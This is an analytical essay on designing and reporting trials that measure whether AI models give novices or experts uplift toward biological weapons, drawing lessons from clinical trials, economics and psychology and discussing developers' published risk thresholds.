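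Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds in words rather than numbers. The version that took effect in July applies CB-1 to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 originally covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use new weapons with the potential for far more damage than past catastrophes. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description, because they made such teams generally more productive. It had intended a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording.

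Anthropic changed its threshold in May. To meet it, a model must now "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-funded team would have to be able to complete the whole process, from design to use, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

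The new wording is better in that it specifies a team, a task and a standard of comparison that outsiders could dispute. But it also raised the threshold when Anthropic's models had arguably crossed the old one. Anthropic gave its reason before making the change, which makes the change easier to defend than an unexplained one, but it had already tested a model by then.

The companies also differ in what they compare the model with. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, while Amazon's definition compares the model with whatever else is publicly available. A new model that only matches a publicly available one provides no uplift under Amazon's definition but could provide a great deal under Anthropic's. Anthropic's baseline is better for judging how dangerous the world has become, while Amazon's is better for judging what one more release would change.

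### Fixed margins or overall judgement

Anthropic has gradually moved away from fixed tests. Since October 2024 it has required a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, rather than results on tests named in advance. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. The February 2026 revision, which emphasizes total risk, moved further away from fixed tests.

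Anthropic still uses numerical thresholds, but only as guidance. For Mythos Preview, it treated a median expert rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. It would have taken ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a sign of possible CB-2 ability. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

This flexibility is reasonable because a precise number can be badly chosen, and it applies to a stand-in task rather than to an attack. Trials are also slow. Righetti counted four new frontier models launched during Active Site's trial. He calls trials perhaps "first among equals" as a source of evidence, because participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well and the trial may therefore understate what it can do. Even a precise-sounding definition can be hard to apply. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated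 AI research, which includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

But a company that relies on overall judgement can always conclude that its latest model is below the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had relied. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, the final decision belongs to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, are told afterwards. Their approval is required only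 when the case depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. In the diabetes trials, by contrast, the FDA set the limit that the company had to meet.

The case for a fixed margin is strongest when a trial has a clear endpoint and a known base rate, as laboratory and hacking trials now do. A margin doesn't have to replace judgement. FDA reviewers could use the agency's warning about a risk ratio of 1.5 to be stricter than the limit, but not more lenient. A developer could likewise err towards caution by publishing a margin before the trial and applying its stronger safeguards unless the result rules out an effect larger than that margin. Anthropic's precautionary protections for CB-1 already work in a similar way, but the company has no numerical threshold for deciding when they are unnecessary.

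Righetti's METR post adds a practical reason to decide early which trial results would require safeguards. Safeguards take months to build, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed. He proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. Some models would then be on sale for months before a trial had tested them, which he considers tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards. The FDA's two limits suggest that a company that controls access to its model could release it under a looser margin and meet a stricter one later. A developer that lets people download its model can't recall it, so it would need to meet the stricter margin before release.

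## What carries over from clinical trials and what does not

Researchers have judged success in uplift trials in very different ways:

| Trial | Judges | Blind to arm? | Timing of the rule | Endpoint | Margin or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack plans, 2024 | Eight experts | Not stated | Not stated | Expert score for a plan | None |
| OpenAI, written answers, 2024 | Two experts and an AI model | Yes | No dated plan mentioned | Rubric points | A score of 8, for individuals only |
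| Anthropic, weapons acquisition, 2025 | Deloitte | Not stated | Date not given | Rubric points | Ratios of 2.8 and 5 |
| Anthropic, virology protocol, 2025–26 | Number not given | Not stated | In advance, changed in 2026 | Rubric points, later critical failures | 4.5 failures, later 1.8 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Mostly answer keys | Not needed for most tasks | When experts wrote the keys | Test score, a surrogate | None stated |
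| Active Site, 2026 | Instruments and staff | Yes | In advance, with later changes made blind | All-of composite of three laboratory tasks | None |
| RAND, cyberattacks, 2026 | A program that checked flags | Not needed | When organisers set the flags | Completed attack chain | None stated |
| Amazon, attack plans, 2026 | Experts | Yes | Numerical rule, date not given | Expert scores | 10% of the scale |

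Active Site did most of what a medical journal would require but set no margin. Amazon set a threshold that could not rule out uplift.

### Which clinical practices help, and for which outcomes

A committee like RECORD's is worthwhile when experts have to judge written plans, but it adds little when a machine counts living cells or a program checks a flag. Having two readers score separately, with a rule for settling disagreements and a second look at rejected cases, would have removed many of the doubts about how RAND and Anthropic graded the plans in their studies.

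Even in those trials, a small blinded panel is useful for cases the instrument can't settle. The guidance on uplift studies in *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a participant who contaminates a shared laboratory hood and spoils other people's samples. Someone has to decide whether the affected participants get another attempt, and that person shouldn't know which arm those participants are in.

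Blinded assessment helps most when scoring depends heavily on judgement, so trials of written plans need it more than laboratory or hacking trials do. Blinding also works least well for written plans, because the prose can reveal which arm a participant was in. Researchers can blind other staff too with little extra effort. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, data collectors could not see the answers to the unpublished tests and learned the results only after collection had finished. They therefore could not coach participants towards a right answer or adjust the study if one arm took an early lead.

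Prespecification needs the least adaptation and helps with every kind of outcome. It may matter even more here than in medicine, because uplift researchers usually have to invent their definition of success, whereas heart researchers can choose between established definitions of a heart attack. An untested definition is likely to be poor, as Active Site found when it had to relax its pipetting standard on the second day. The remedy is to run a pilot and revise the rules before finalizing them.

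Composite endpoints need more care. An all-of composite suits an attack in which every step is essential, but there may be several routes to an attack, and the attacker needs only one to work. Suppose route A has a 5% chance of success and route B has 1%. A model does nothing for route A but raises route B to 15%. A trial of route A would correctly find no uplift, yet the chance of success for an attacker who picks the better route has risen from 5% to 15%. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly said that studies have to restrict the routes to study anything, so finding no uplift on one doesn't rule it out on the others. All-of composites are therefore best for one clearly described route, with results for each component reported beside the overall result.

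Reporting standards carry over well, although none yet fits uplift trials completely. CONSORT covers the trial itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society helped develop, covers what a developer should publish about tests for chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. When people do the grading, developers should report how many graders there were, their qualifications, how they worked, and how well they agreed. Developers should also state which results would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, how long they had to interpret the evidence before release, and whether anyone on the team disagreed.

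Version 1 of STREAM covers benchmarks, and an appendix adds provisional advice on uplift studies. Its criteria on grading and interpretation would apply almost unchanged to a trial of written plans. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared recent releases with STREAM, argued that fuller reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. However, STREAM measures only how openly a developer reports, so a badly designed trial could still earn full marks.

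*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests checking whether a conclusion goes too far by trying to write it as one sentence that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. For Active Site, the sentence would be that, among novices in an equipped laboratory, eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models changed completion of three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to 7), compared with internet access alone. The claim "AI does not help novices make viruses" fails this test because it leaves out the kind of AI access, the interval, the comparison and the period.

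### Where economics and psychology are better guides

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people who had worked on uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. They sorted the problems the interviewees described into nine groups. Two members of the team separately rated how specific each problem is to language models, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Rating | Meaning | Problems |
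|---|---|---|
| One star | Familiar from other trials, and the usual remedies mostly work | Measuring the right thing; recruiting the right people; documenting the study; interpreting results across models and over time |
| Two stars | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing a control condition; differences in skill with AI; contact between the arms; participants' expectations |
| Three stars | Specific to language models | The model changes during the study |

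The ratings describe how new a problem is, not how hard it is. Measurement gets one star, although it may be the hardest problem in a trial about weapons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews give little insight into the trials that developers run on their own models.

The medical model is weakest on the two-star problems. According to the guidelines for AI trials, even the versions of CONSORT and SPIRIT for medical AI assume a fixed treatment, a clinical outcome and an established regulator. Paskov and colleagues think uplift researchers make far too little use of medicine, psychology and economics. For several of the two-star problems, psychology and economics have more to offer than medicine.

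Economists often study treatments that spread from one person to another. If participants share what they learned from a chatbot, the control arm gets some of the treatment and the measured uplift shrinks. One solution is to assign whole classes or offices to an arm, so that people who talk to each other are in the same arm. With groups of m people whose results have a correlation of r within each group, this takes 1 + (m − 1)r times as many participants, or 1.9 times as many for groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1. Active Site instead put the arms in separate rooms and blocked email and messaging apps, which takes fewer participants but works only while people are in the building.

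Another idea from economics is to study a product launch. A company that can't give everyone a new model at once could choose at random who gets it first, then compare those people with the ones still waiting. This would work well for programming or office work, where the results are common and easy to record. Researchers would learn little about weapons this way, because the outcome they would have to measure is attacks, which are rare.

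Psychologists have more experience with participants who know which treatment they are getting. Interviewees disagreed more about whether to remove the effect of participants' expectations than about whether expectations matter. Expectations bias an estimate of what the model itself contributes, but they belong in a prediction of what attackers will do, because a real attacker also knows that he is using AI and may try harder because of it. Researchers should decide before the trial starts which of these they want to estimate, and measure participants' expectations either way.

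Skill with AI needs similar treatment. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to an arm, so the training could not favour the AI arm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that use of the models still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words) per person, with no clear link between heavier use and success at cell culture. Testing AI skill at the start would let researchers balance the arms and check whether skilled users gained more.

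The social sciences also have evidence of how much a result depends on the analyst. The guidelines cite a project in which independent researchers reanalysed published data using other defensible methods. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates closely matched the original. Uplift researchers could invite a second team to reanalyse their data before a company acts on a result. Medicine remains the better model for judging individual cases, since economists mostly measure outcomes, such as earnings, that don't need a committee to judge them.

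### An outcome that nobody observes

CAST exposed a misleading surrogate because its investigators could count deaths. No trial can use biological attacks as an outcome, and real attacks are too rare to show whether people who do well in a laboratory exercise would succeed in carrying out an attack. Better adjudication can make an uplift endpoint more consistent, but it can't show that the endpoint predicts harm.

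Researchers can still test some of the links between the exercise and an attack. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announced a project on how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability. Even if the project succeeds, researchers will have to judge how laboratory ability relates to the ability to carry out an attack.

That judgement can at least be made before the results are in. One interviewee suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, how good a stand-in the task is and what each result would imply. Parry and colleagues did part of this when they collected forecasts of Active Site's result and also recorded how the forecasters' views of the risk changed afterwards. Righetti reports in his post for METR that several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

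It would be better to ask experts before the trial how likely a serious attack would be under each possible result. An expert might put the yearly chance at 1% if the trial finds no uplift and 3% if it finds a doubling. If an expert gives the same figure for both, the trial can't change that person's mind, and the researchers should probably look for another endpoint. These figures are only opinions that nobody can score against real attacks, but researchers can score the same experts' predictions of the trial's result, which gives some idea of whose judgement to trust.

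### The best performer and the average

A doctor choosing a drug usually wants to know what it does for a typical patient, while a security official may care more about the one person in a hundred who succeeds. Suppose a model does nothing for 98% of people but enables the other 2% to complete a task they could not do alone. The average success rate rises by only 2 points, and an AI arm of 100 people has a 13% chance of including no one from that 2%.

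Comparing the best performer in each arm is a poor solution because one exceptional person can decide the result. If the model has no effect and the arms are equal in size, the best performer overall will be in the AI arm half the time. Comparing the top half or top tenth of each arm gives steadier results, as long as researchers use the same fraction for both. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports average scores for all participants and for the top half. For a misuse trial, the number of people who fully succeed is usually more useful, and researchers can preregister it as an outcome.

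Researchers can also recruit people who are more likely to succeed, much as the FDA had diabetes trials include high-risk patients. In Active Site's control arm, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so a screening test might work. If screening raised the control arm's completion rate from 6.6% to 12%, a study would need about 170 people in each arm to detect a doubling, compared with roughly 350 without screening. The result would describe capable and persistent novices rather than the average novice, but they are closer to the people of concern.

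### A treatment that changes

Participants in both of the large biology studies gained access to new models partway through, which is the only problem that Paskov and colleagues rated as specific to language models. Active Site's participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it.

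Such changes don't necessarily bias a trial. If everyone in the AI arm gets the new model on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but it estimates the effect of having the newest models over those weeks, not of any one model. Changes are more harmful when the company doesn't announce them or when only some participants get the new version. The best solution is for the developer to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study. Researchers who want to reflect real-world use can allow updates, provided they record who had which version and when.

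Results still go out of date when a trial uses a frozen model. In a footnote to his METR post, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. Medical researchers call a similar design a platform trial. Righetti writes that most of the cost of Active Site's trial was fixed, so adding another model would have been straightforward.

A continuous trial has to keep recruiting control participants because search engines and websites also improve. Suppose 6% of the control arm succeeds in spring and 10% in autumn, while 12% of participants with a new model succeed in autumn. The model would appear to double the success rate if compared with the spring controls, but the risk ratio against the autumn controls is 1.2.

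Old transcripts can also help show when a trial's result has become too outdated to rely on. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much less well than 2026 models do. Researchers who keep participants' questions can put them to each new model and see how much the advice has improved, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a trial. This can't show what a novice would have done with the better advice.

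### Novices, experts and attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals and assume that the difference doesn't matter much. Medical trials have a milder version of this problem, since volunteers tend to differ from other patients but still have the disease. Participants in an uplift trial have no wish to attack anyone, and hourly pay doesn't make them as persistent as an attacker. STREAM's guidance suggests adding bonuses for reaching milestones, but warns that bonuses also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

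A deeper disagreement concerns whom the volunteers should represent. One side wants researchers to focus on novices because there are so many of them. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is not a safeguard.

Others think trials of novices give warning too late, because a model will probably first help people with some training, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Some past attacks support this view. Members with scientific training ran the weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

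The dispute depends on how many novices and experts would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, and how much a model would help each group. As an invented example, suppose one person in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack, whatever their education. A country with 250 million adults, of whom 250,000 are trained biologists, would have about 250 novice attackers and a one in four chance of having an expert attacker. If novices succeed 0.01% of the time and experts 10%, each group would be expected to produce 0.025 successful attacks. A model that doubled the experts' success rate would add another 0.025, while one that raised the novices' rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would add 0.225.

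So novices matter more if a model multiplies their chances by a much larger factor than experts' chances, and experts matter more if they benefit years earlier. The assumption that both groups are equally inclined to attack is also doubtful, because an organised group can recruit the expertise it needs. Existing evidence can't settle the question, because Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and the Los Alamos pilot also used beginners.

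Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, but expects them to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure. Experts also differ greatly, so two small arms could easily be unequal.

A crossover trial would help with that last problem. Each expert does two tasks of matched difficulty, one with the model and one without, in random order. If the experts' scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.6, 20 experts give about the same precision as 100 people split between two arms. In drug trials, researchers wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second, but people can't unlearn what they learned from the model, so the two tasks must require different knowledge.

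The most useful participants may be those between novices and senior specialists, such as biology graduates who have worked in a laboratory but never on viruses. They far outnumber senior specialists, and they can act on a model's advice better than novices can.

### Results too hazardous to publish

Medical journals expect researchers to publish their outcome definitions in full. In an attack-planning trial, attackers could use a published list of critical failures to avoid those mistakes, and publishing a plan that nearly worked may be even more dangerous. Withholding this material means that outsiders can't check the grading in the usual way.

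*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is the best available solution, and it is close to what outside reviewers asked of Anthropic. It fits less well with the guidelines for AI trials, which rank transparency in levels, where researchers first disclose what they did, then share their materials, and then have someone independent verify them. A hazardous trial can't share its materials publicly, so it could remain at the first level even if a cleared assessor had checked everything. The guidelines should allow verification without public sharing.

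Secrecy needn't prevent prespecification either. Before the trial, a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document containing its rubric and decision rule. This fingerprint is a short code computed from the document, and it changes if anyone edits the text. The assessor could later confirm that the graders used the same document, and nobody else would have to read it.

Much of the information developers leave out isn't hazardous. One interviewee complained that model cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or did a long planning exercise.

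### Trials that developers run on their own products

GSK also paid for the trial of its own drug, but an FDA reviewer could read hundreds of patients' files, and the agency could make GSK pay for a second committee. Nobody has used comparable powers over an uplift trial.

Medical regulation does not guarantee honesty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying heart data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. The main advantage of regulation is that the records exist and someone can demand them. AI developers could copy this voluntarily by keeping every plan and score sheet and letting an outside group regrade a random sample.

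Selective publication is another risk. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and three of these were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee recommended securing a contractual right to publish before the work starts, though a small research group may not have the bargaining power to insist on it.

It would be better for someone other than the developer to run the trial. Righetti suggests that AI companies pool their contributions or that government institutes run the trials. He estimates that LAB-Bench, a single set of test questions, cost $1 million more than Active Site's trial, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

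Active Site limited its funders' influence fairly well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, among its funders. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. However, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A future trial should keep its funders off any body that decides whether to publish the results.

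### When the agent does the whole task

If an AI agent can complete a task by itself, as agents now can with RAND's hacking challenges, an uplift trial mostly measures whether participants start the agent and do not interfere with it.

Developers are starting to test agents on laboratory science without a person at the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test, included in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2, in which an outside group measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out unaided.

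The best fix is to test the agent alone, people alone and people with the agent on the same task. If the agent alone does as well as the assisted people, the result reflects the agent's own ability, and the developer should judge it against a fixed level of danger. If the assisted people do better than the agent alone, the trial can show which parts of the work still need a person. In biology, these will probably include much of the physical work until laboratory robots become common.

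Some problems of clinical trials are also easier to solve when testing an agent. The agent needs no recruitment, and a developer can run it a thousand times. If none of those runs succeeds, the true success rate under the same conditions is probably below 0.3%. No trial with human participants has approached that precision. Graders still have to decide what counts as success, and they should not know which company built the agent.
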